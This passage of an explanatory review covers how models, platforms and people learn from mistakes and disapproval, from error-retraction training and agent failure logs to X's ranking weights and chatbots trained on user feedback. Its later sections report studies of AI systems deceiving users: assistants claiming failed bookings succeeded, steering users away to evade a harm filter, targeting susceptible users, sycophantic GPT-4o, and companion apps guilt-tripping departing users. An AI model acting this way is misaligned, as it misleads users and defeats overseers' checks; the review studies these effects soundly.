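The researchers also tried data that was easier to produce, in which the "mistake" was a later step from the same solution. This raised accuracy to 95.5% at the 10% rate but lowered it to 74.6% at the 50% rate. Masking the fake mistakes didn't help (73.1%), so learning to write them can't be the only reason the model got worse. Some of these steps were valid where they appeared, so the model may have learned to retract valid steps.

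These results probably make corrected mistakes look safer than they are in ordinary conversations. The inserted mistakes were random, and each was followed by a retraction marker before the model had used it. Real mistakes are often popular misconceptions, so the same wrong answer can recur across many conversations. The correction may also come only after a long wrong reply.

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on corrected mistakes in a more realistic setting. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models to start calling tools before a user has finished speaking, so some early calls are bound to be wrong. In 10% of the training examples, the model makes a wrong call and later changes or cancels it. The researchers describe masking the last token before an interruption but don't mention masking the wrong calls.

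On a test of personal-assistant tasks, the two models scored 62.1% and 65.2%, compared with 65.6% and 66.8% for versions that waited for the whole request, so the wrong calls evidently did little harm there. The gap was wider on requests that people had spoken, with hesitations and changes of mind (13.6% against 22.0%, and 15.3% against 19.2%), and the models sometimes repeated actions. The mistakes in the training data could have contributed, but so could the difficulty of acting on an incomplete request. Hooper and colleagues didn't train a version with the wrong calls masked, which would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

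Training against a mistake isn't always a safe substitute for masking it. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) included certain passwords only in examples that trained a 160-million-parameter model not to produce them. The model still produced those passwords 13% more often than chance. Roger designed the training to cause this effect, so the result shows that such leaks are possible, not that they are common.

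### Mistakes that stay in the context

A mistake can also affect a model without any training, while the mistake remains in the **context**, the text the model reads before it writes its next output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To test the effect of past errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong.

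The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong totals. The researchers marked an answer right if it correctly added the new number to the previous total, so inheriting a wrong total didn't count against a model. Larger models handled a long, error-free history better, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the pattern, because the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

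Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or working out each turn afresh may have prevented the effect. Removing old turns from the context helped a model that didn't reason, but this only suits tasks where the old turns no longer matter. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

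Sinha and colleagues' histories contained errors but no corrections. An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), did include feedback. Models sorted queries into categories, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. The model was told whether each answer was right, and the exchange stayed in its context.

The models learned little when the context kept both right and wrong answers, but learned well when it kept only the right ones. With a random selection of its own right answers in the context, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 6.2% to 72.2% on the bank queries. This may be partly because "wrong" rules out only one of 77 categories, while "right" identifies the correct one. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models that reason may make better use of negative feedback.

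### What failed actions cost an agent

An agent's context fills up with failed actions and error messages as it works. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no error text, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could explain this difference, because they cause both more errors and more failures.

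To separate the two, Wang and colleagues paused attempts a quarter of the way or halfway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the game state or the number of actions left. In other copies of the same attempts, they inserted neutral text of equal length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Turns inserted | Errors, at a quarter | Neutral text, at a quarter | Errors, at half | Neutral text, at half |
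|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The errors lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. The difference didn't grow steadily with the number of errors, and with three insertions, neutral text alone produced about two-thirds of the drop. Much of the harm from a long record of failures may therefore come from its length.

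Deleting the most recent failure from an attempt raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but this larger gain is hard to interpret because deletion also shortens the context, and because the result covers only attempts with at least two failures, in which the agent may have been stuck in a loop.

The insertion experiment is good evidence that failures left in the context can do harm, and three repeats gave similar results, but it covers only one model and one game. The researchers also limited the model to 256 tokens per turn in their main ALFWorld runs, which leaves little room for reasoning. Models that reason at length might be harmed less, since reasoning removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

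### Training agents to fail less often

Wang and colleagues then trained agents to make fewer failed calls, with a method called Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS). It calculates one advantage from whether the attempt succeeded and another from the share of its tool calls that ran. It standardises each within the group of attempts, as GRPO does, and then mixes them:

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A^{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A^{\text{valid calls}}$$

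Even if every attempt in a group succeeds, those with fewer failed calls still get a positive advantage. An attempt with no calls gets the lowest possible validity score, so the agent can't score well on validity by never using its tools. But it could raise its share of valid calls by adding easy calls it doesn't need.

$\lambda$ controls how much validity counts relative to success. In a group of two attempts, suppose one succeeds despite some failed calls and the other fails with no failed calls. Each attempt's success and validity advantages are equal and opposite, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ they cancel out and the model learns nothing from the success. At 0.17, the value used for ALFWorld, success counts for much more than validity.

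The table gives the results for two model sizes on ALFWorld. "Error text" is the average share of the context taken up by failed actions and their error messages.

| Training | 4B success | 4B error text | 8B success | 8B error text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 6.7% |
| Outcome-only reward | 17.8% | 23.7% | 31.2% | 8.7% |
| Valid calls added to the reward | 20.9% | 36.1% | 33.6% | 8.0% |
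| TFAS | 24.3% | 10.1% | 41.2% | 2.8% |

Wang and colleagues also trained agents to solve mathematics problems with code and to read charts with visual tools. Across all six combinations of model and task, TFAS beat the outcome-only reward by 3.3 to 10.0 points and reduced error text by 26.5% to 67.7%. Training with the outcome-only reward increased error text in all six, though mostly by small amounts. Error text can increase even when fewer attempts contain errors. For the 8B model on ALFWorld, the share of attempts with any error fell from 27.0% to 18.3%, so the attempts that still had errors must have contained more error text.

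The researchers point out that TFAS improved success most where it removed the most error text. This could be because cleaner contexts help, or because an agent that is better at the task makes fewer errors. Their own comparison shows that success can improve without a cleaner context. When they added valid calls directly to the reward, the 4B model's success rate rose by 3.1 points while its error text increased by half. Both models showed the same pattern on mathematics, on a smaller scale.

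### Turning a critique into a better first attempt

A developer can also use a critique to produce a corrected attempt and train the model on that, leaving out the mistake. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, do this in five steps:

1. The model attempts a task and receives a score and written feedback.
2. If the score is low, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and how to improve.
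3. It tries again with the task and the reflection in its context, but not the failed attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on all three pieces of text. Each attempt earns its own score, and the reflection earns the score of the second attempt.
5. The model trains to produce successful second attempts from the task alone.

The last step uses the ordinary prediction loss, with the second attempt $y_2$ as the target and only the task $x$ before it:

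$$L = -\log \pi(y_2 \mid x) \quad \text{if } r_2 > 0$$

In the arithmetic example, the model would learn to answer 102 directly after the question. The reinforcement-learning step still includes the failed attempt but gives it no reward for the successful retry. If that attempt scores 0, the lowest possible score, its advantage can't be positive, so the update doesn't reinforce the mistake.

A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.87. Its score on questions that require several searches rose less, from 0.45 to 0.56. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less on both tasks.

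Shi and colleagues also tried replacing the reflection with the whole failed attempt and a general instruction to improve. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.60, below the 0.86 it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop fits the evidence that failed attempts in the context do harm, but losing the reflection could also explain it. Reflections can also be wrong. The full method saves successful reflections for later tasks, but the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Sokoban without the saved ones (0.24 against 0.20).

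A model trained on guided retries will later have to work without the guidance. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) describes a method that first rewrites these attempts to remove explicit references to the guidance, because the model might otherwise learn to refer to advice it no longer has. Rewriting can't supply missing knowledge, so if the feedback gave away the answer, the model may learn that answer without learning how to find it.

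In Shi and colleagues' fifth step, the model also learns nothing from a task if its retry fails. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) proposes training on the model's written account of what went wrong, even without a successful retry. This lets the model learn from more of its failures, but with less evidence that its account is correct.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store an agent's lessons from failed tasks in small sets of added weights. After failing a task, the agent writes a reflection and turns it into at most 24 short examples of what to do. A LoRA update trains the agent on these examples rather than on the failed attempt. The agent then retries the task with the new weights and saves them for similar tasks.

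On 165 research questions, this raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.8% to 55.8%. Part of the gain came from retrying, since allowing up to three plain attempts per question raised the rate to 49.7%. Training on the reflections worked 10.3 points better than leaving them in the context. Ye and colleagues had found that small LoRA updates were bad at teaching a model to correct its mistakes, but Kansal and colleagues use them for something easier, teaching only the right behaviour for one kind of task. The agent did worse with weights from an unrelated lesson than with no lesson.

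## Do social platforms treat disapproval as engagement?

When developers train an agent on its failures, they choose which text it learns from. A social platform trains its ranking system on whatever users do, so a user who writes "this is disgusting" under a post supplies training data without meaning to. Disapproval can reward both the ranking system, which learns what to show each user, and the person who wrote the post, who sees the votes and replies before writing the next one.

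### How a ranking system scores an angry reply

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so the platform has to choose for them. It does this largely by predicting reactions. For each viewer and post, a model estimates the probability of every reaction that the platform tracks. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

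$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, P(k \mid \text{viewer}, \text{post})$$

The designers set the weights $w_k$, and the model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The formula has a term for replies but doesn't distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones. If a user keeps arguing under posts about one politician, the predicted probability of a reply to the next such post rises, and so does the post's score.

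X (formerly Twitter) published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the published code, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The "not interested" button had a weight of −43.2 that month, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, commentator Mick's summary of a later release.

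Suppose a viewer follows the authors of two posts, one infuriating and one pleasant, and the model makes these predictions:

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Infuriating post | Pleasant post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1% | 20% |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.205** | **0.150** |

The infuriating post ranks higher, although the viewer is twenty times as likely to like the other one. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the viewer will press "not interested" on the infuriating post, that post scores 0.162 and still ranks higher. At 0.2% it scores 0.119 and ranks lower, and at 0.5% its score is negative. The same annoyance can therefore raise or lower a post's rank, depending on whether the model predicts that the viewer will argue or press the button.

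These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of reactions, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights partly compensate for how rare some reactions are. The predicted chance of a report is usually tiny, so reports need a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

### What the weights have been

Facebook is the best-known platform to have counted disapproval as engagement. Drawing on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's ranking algorithm began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Under that weighting, 30 angry reactions counted for more than 100 likes.

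Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger, when the same weight applied to all five new reactions. The magazine Reason added that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. Both points fairly correct the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. But the problem remains, because a ranking system compares individual posts, and *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* notes that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and health misinformation. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that this had no effect on engagement.

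Twitter's 2023 code weighted replies much more heavily than likes or retweets. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports one reading of the published weights, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered 75. A hostile exchange between two users would therefore have scored very highly. (Other accounts put a reply at 27 likes, not 27 retweets. Twitter revised the file soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference.) The formula did count some disapproval against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that it also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet".

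X published more code in January 2026, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that it helped much in understanding the feed. The August release, which included the actual weights, was more informative. By then X had changed how it treated replies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, a "15x boost" that X gave the predictor for friends' posts in July 2026 reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

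The published code makes a smaller change than "15x" suggests. It adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original, so the weight quadruples. The weight for all other posts stays at 5. In the example, the infuriating post would still score 0.205, but a friend's post with a 3% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like would go from 0.175 to 0.625 and overtake it. The boost ranks friends' posts above arguments with strangers, but it also makes an angry reply to a friend count for more. Bier's figure for the reduction is one executive's statement, with no published measurements to support it.

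The newest release, from early December 2026, goes further. Mick lists these weights:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A block counts for less than a mute. That is odd if the weights measure only how much the viewer minds the post, but less odd if they also adjust for how often people block and mute. The penalty for "not interested" has grown in every release Mick compares. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says that predicted replies to those posts don't count. Without its reply points, the infuriating post in the example would fall from 0.205 to 0.005. Mick couldn't confirm that X already excludes these replies, because the last switch isn't in the public code. It also isn't clear that the label would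 catch a post that enrages people without asking them for anything.

### Do people want what they react to?

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. Through each user's browser, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

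The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. For political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06), but liked its political choices less than the recent tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

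This shows that engagement and stated preference come apart, but not that disapproval is the reason. People also repost angry messages because they agree with them. A further comparison gives a better clue. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less hostility than the algorithm's list, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So the hostility that people got and didn't want was mostly aimed at them, which is what one would expect if the algorithm were counting their objections as interest. (The researchers could only reorder about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a real feed ranked this way might look different.)

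In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined each kind of reaction separately. They asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in a set of posts, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and −1 means they are reversed.

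| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they replied to content almost regardless of whether it did. Since the algorithm weighted replies heavily, Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts they object to, see more of them, and reply again. They say they haven't tested this causally. The data on replies are also thin, since replies made up 6.8% of the 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, or about 65 replies.

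Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, since likes and reposts, which went to agreeable posts, were far more common than replies. The study supports the narrower claim that one rare kind of reaction is a poor guide to what people value, and that X gave it a lot of weight. Bier's account of the reply predictor is probably better evidence for the loop. Both studies predate X's changes of 2026, so neither can show how much of the effect remains.

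### Does the dislike button work?

If arguing with a post can bring more like it, users can try the button for disapproval instead. In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether such buttons work on YouTube, with 22,722 volunteers and data on about 568 million videos.

*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* describes a study in which volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on video thumbnails. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or, for the control group, nothing. The control group matters because recommendations change anyway, so a person who sees fewer similar videos after pressing the button might have seen fewer without pressing it.

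Compared with sending no feedback, sending YouTube a dislike prevented 12% of recommendations similar to videos people had rejected, and sending "not interested" prevented 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. The largest reduction was almost half, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

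YouTube replied that the method ignored how its controls work. The size of the effect does depend on how similar a video must be to count as unwanted, and a button may be meant to reject only one video, not its subject. Still, it is fairly clear that a dislike was, on average, a weak correction and not a reward. The figures describe YouTube as it was in 2022.

Platforms may also lose little by taking disapproval seriously. Facebook's engagement held up after it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds didn't reduce how often they liked and shared posts. They also cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking partly by survey answers can help keep users. But few people answer surveys or press "show less", while all users produce engagement data whenever they use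 the platform.

### How people post after being voted down

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied how people responded to votes on their comments, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four news sites, CNN, Breitbart, IGN and Allkpop. People whose comments were poorly rated then posted more often, wrote worse comments and voted others down more. People whose comments were well rated neither improved nor posted more, and those who got no feedback were the most likely to leave.

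People who write bad comments tend to write more bad comments, so Cheng and colleagues needed a fair comparison. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone, and used the prediction $q$ as a measure of quality. They then looked for pairs of authors whose comments had nearly identical predictions,

$$|q(a_0) - q(b_0)| \le 0.0001$$

where readers had received $a_0$ well and $b_0$ badly. The two authors also had to have written similar amounts and done about equally well in the past. The researchers compared the quality of each author's next three comments with that of the first. Because $q$ depends only on the text, a drop in it can't simply mean that readers had taken against the author.

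Even with $q$ matched to four decimal places, two comments could differ a great deal in ways that readers noticed, because the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual share of up-votes. If one author was calm and the other was losing their temper, and the model didn't detect the difference, the angry author would get more down-votes and write worse comments afterwards, even if the votes had no effect.

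"Badly received" was also relative to each site. It meant the bottom quarter of comments with at least ten votes, ranked by share of up-votes. The cutoff was 73% on CNN but 96% on Breitbart, where a comment with 19 up-votes and one down-vote would have counted as badly received. Some of these commenters may not have felt punished.

If down-votes really led to more bad comments, as Cheng and colleagues report, then they were reinforcers, and the result contradicts the assumption that a down-vote is a punisher. Cheng and colleagues present it as contradicting operant conditioning, the theory that consequences shape behaviour, but it doesn't quite do that.

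Something about the disapproval itself seems to have made down-voted authors post more. People who got no feedback left, which fits the idea that authors wanted attention, like the children in clinics whose misbehaviour continued because adults responded to it. But up-votes are attention too, and well-received authors didn't post more. Down-voted authors may have come back to defend themselves or to retaliate, which would explain why they voted others down. They may also have stopped bothering to write carefully for an audience that disliked them.

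### When disapproval does reduce the behaviour

Removing a comment seems to work better than voting it down. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) examines ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Moderators there sometimes take a while to delete a comment, and the commenter keeps posting in the meantime. The researchers used this delay to separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the commenter already being in the mood to break the rules, which Cheng's matching could not fully do. Immediately after a deletion, commenters broke the rules less, but the researchers found no evidence of other improvements.

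*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) compared Facebook comments that scored just above and just below the threshold for automatic action. Such comments are nearly alike, so the comparison is close to a random experiment. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, while hiding it had little effect. Deletion may work differently from down-votes partly because it ends the argument, whereas a down-voted comment stays up and can keep collecting replies.

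Expecting disapproval may affect users less than receiving it. When X stopped showing who had liked a post, people could like embarrassing posts privately, but *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that engagement with such posts did not increase.

Replies can also help, depending on what they contain. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Twitter users who had posted hateful messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or no reply. Replies that appealed to empathy for the people targeted slightly reduced hate speech over the following weeks. Jokes and warnings about the consequences had no consistent effect. But on a platform that ranks posts higher when it predicts replies, even a reply that persuades the poster can lead the ranking system to show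 the replier similar posts.

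## Do chat assistants learn from users' complaints in the wrong direction?

Developers of chat assistants, like social platforms, have to decide how to count a hostile reply. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer and the user types, "No, that's wrong, try again." Training may treat that message as a success or a failure, depending on what the developer measures. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list signals that a company can collect from people using its chatbot. They include whether the user keeps talking, whether they come back the next day, whether they press thumbs up or down, and how positive their next message is. The complaint scores differently under each:

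| Signal | Score for the wrong answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Success | The user sent another message |
| Return visits | Success if the user comes back, failure if not | The signal ignores why they came back |
| Thumbs up or down | Failure, if the user presses the button | A typed complaint leaves no rating |
| A classifier that reads the next message | Failure | "Try again" implies that the answer was wrong |

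Rewarding return visits probably penalizes wrong answers on average. Han and colleagues found that among users of Meta's chatbot, a thumbs-down rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and an individual user may well come back because the assistant hasn't solved the problem.

No published study shows a deployed assistant provoking complaints because complaints were rewarded. Some companies have tuned chatbots on signals in which a complaint counts as success, so the incentive has existed. But in most of the side effects that developers have reported from live systems, models learned to avoid complaints, sometimes by flattering users or by not doing work that users might object to.

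### Chatbots tuned for longer conversations

The clearest case of the incentive comes from the companion app Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a chatbot's reply 1 (engaging) if the user wrote anything back and 0 if not. Under this rule, a chatbot that answers a question correctly gets a 0 if the user leaves satisfied without replying. If a chatbot instead answers wrongly, the user complains, and the chatbot then answers correctly before the user leaves, the wrong answer gets a 1 and the correct one gets a 0.

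A stricter version of the rule required two more messages from the user. In this example, it would give the wrong answer a 0, but a 1 if the user also sent a message of thanks. This version lengthened conversations more than the original did.

The researchers trained a small reward model to predict the label. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. They also tried a label based on the app's "regenerate" button, which users press when they want a different reply, and a third label that combined the two. A 30-day experiment compared each version with a chatbot that had no reward model:

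| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerate requests | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If rewarding replies had made the chatbot provoke corrections, regenerate requests should have gone up. They fell by about as much as they did under the label designed to reduce them. (The paper calls all these figures "improvements", but a negative one here almost certainly means fewer requests.)

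This is weak evidence against the exploit. Irvine and colleagues didn't count complaints that users typed. The reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot already tended to write, so the chatbot had little chance to develop new ways to annoy people. People also use Chai mainly for entertainment, so they have fewer factual errors to correct than users of a homework assistant would.

Using the label that counted a request for another reply as a failure brought back about twice as many extra users as using the label that rewarded any reply, even though it barely lengthened conversations. A company that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason not to count every message as a success. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the Microsoft chatbot Zo, found a similar split among Zo's heaviest users. People who had very long sessions had fewer of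 them, though the study can't show whether the long sessions put them off.

### Replies to people who say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to try to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth app, designed for mental wellbeing, never did this.

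The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
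|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

Anger helped explain why users sent more messages and words in response to all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people sent a few quick retorts and left. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the continued conversations. Three-quarters of these users repeated that they were leaving, and about one in seven objected to the chatbot's behaviour, including one in three of those whose arm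 the chatbot had "grabbed".

A chatbot can get more messages by annoying people, and a system that counts messages would score the annoyance as success. A system that counts return visits would probably score it as failure, since the arm-grabbing reply increased both messages and people's stated intention to quit. The "one more thing" reply is more worrying commercially, because it produced the most messages without making people any more likely to say they would quit.

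The evidence about anger is weaker than the evidence about the messages. The researchers assigned the replies at random, but they asked about anger only after the conversation, so arguing with the chatbot may have made people angrier. People rated their intention to quit after reading a short exchange with a fictional company's app; they were not deciding whether to delete a real one.

The study also can't show why the real apps reply like this. Their developers may have trained them on engagement, instructed them to be clingy, or trained them on romantic fiction full of dramatic farewells. Chai, whose published work used message counts, had the lowest rate of the five manipulative apps, at 13.5%. This makes message counts a poor explanation for the differences between apps, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause, because Chai's methods may have changed since 2023.

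### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A bad rating correctly counts against the answer a user disliked, but an assistant can avoid bad ratings without giving better answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

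A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but people also press it when they dislike a correct answer. An assistant can avoid the bad rating by giving in to a mistaken user, as models often do when someone argues with them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of that model's sycophancy, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

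It is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report results for a version trained without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users in a small trial liked it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at getting thumbs-ups.

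Meta's experiment used a different rating, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a Love reaction. The training data labeled those replies 1 and all others 0, so a reply that drew a complaint got the same label as one that satisfied a user who didn't react.

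In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. Training too hard on the signal also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Rewarding a higher message count would have discouraged these endings. At the same point in a conversation, the Love signal can push a chatbot to say goodbye too early while the message count pushes it not to say goodbye at all.

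### Hiding errors from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when honest replies get bad ratings. They had language models play the users and rate the assistant's replies. They then trained the assistant over several rounds, each with new conversations, to make well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

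In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted the error, so their complaints punished it for telling the truth. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

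The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filtering model detected less reliably. In a separate task on personal advice, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

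Williams and colleagues first found these effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No other group seems to have directly replicated the results. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human evaluators' judgements made models better at convincing the evaluators of wrong answers. That study supports the general mechanism in real people, but not the specific behaviours. Williams and colleagues partly designed the simulated users' ratings themselves, so their experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real users give them.

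### Reading the user's next message

A classifier that reads the next message can detect complaints from people who never press a rating button. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that trains a personal agent while people use it. After each reply, a judge model reads the user's next message and scores the reply +1, 0 or −1. The judge's instructions list "try again" and "no, I meant" among the signs of failure, so the reply that drew the complaint in the example would score −1. A reply scores +1 if the user thanks the agent or moves on to the next step.

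A live user sees only one reply, so the system has no group of scores to average and uses the score itself as the advantage. A score of −1 therefore always trains the model to make that reply less likely. Under GRPO's usual averaging, a −1 would have no effect if every other reply in the group had also scored −1.

The system also uses the content of the complaint. If the user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge turns this into a short hint. The agent then reads the original request with the hint attached, and training moves its probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. This trains the agent to answer the original request better without needing the complaint next time.

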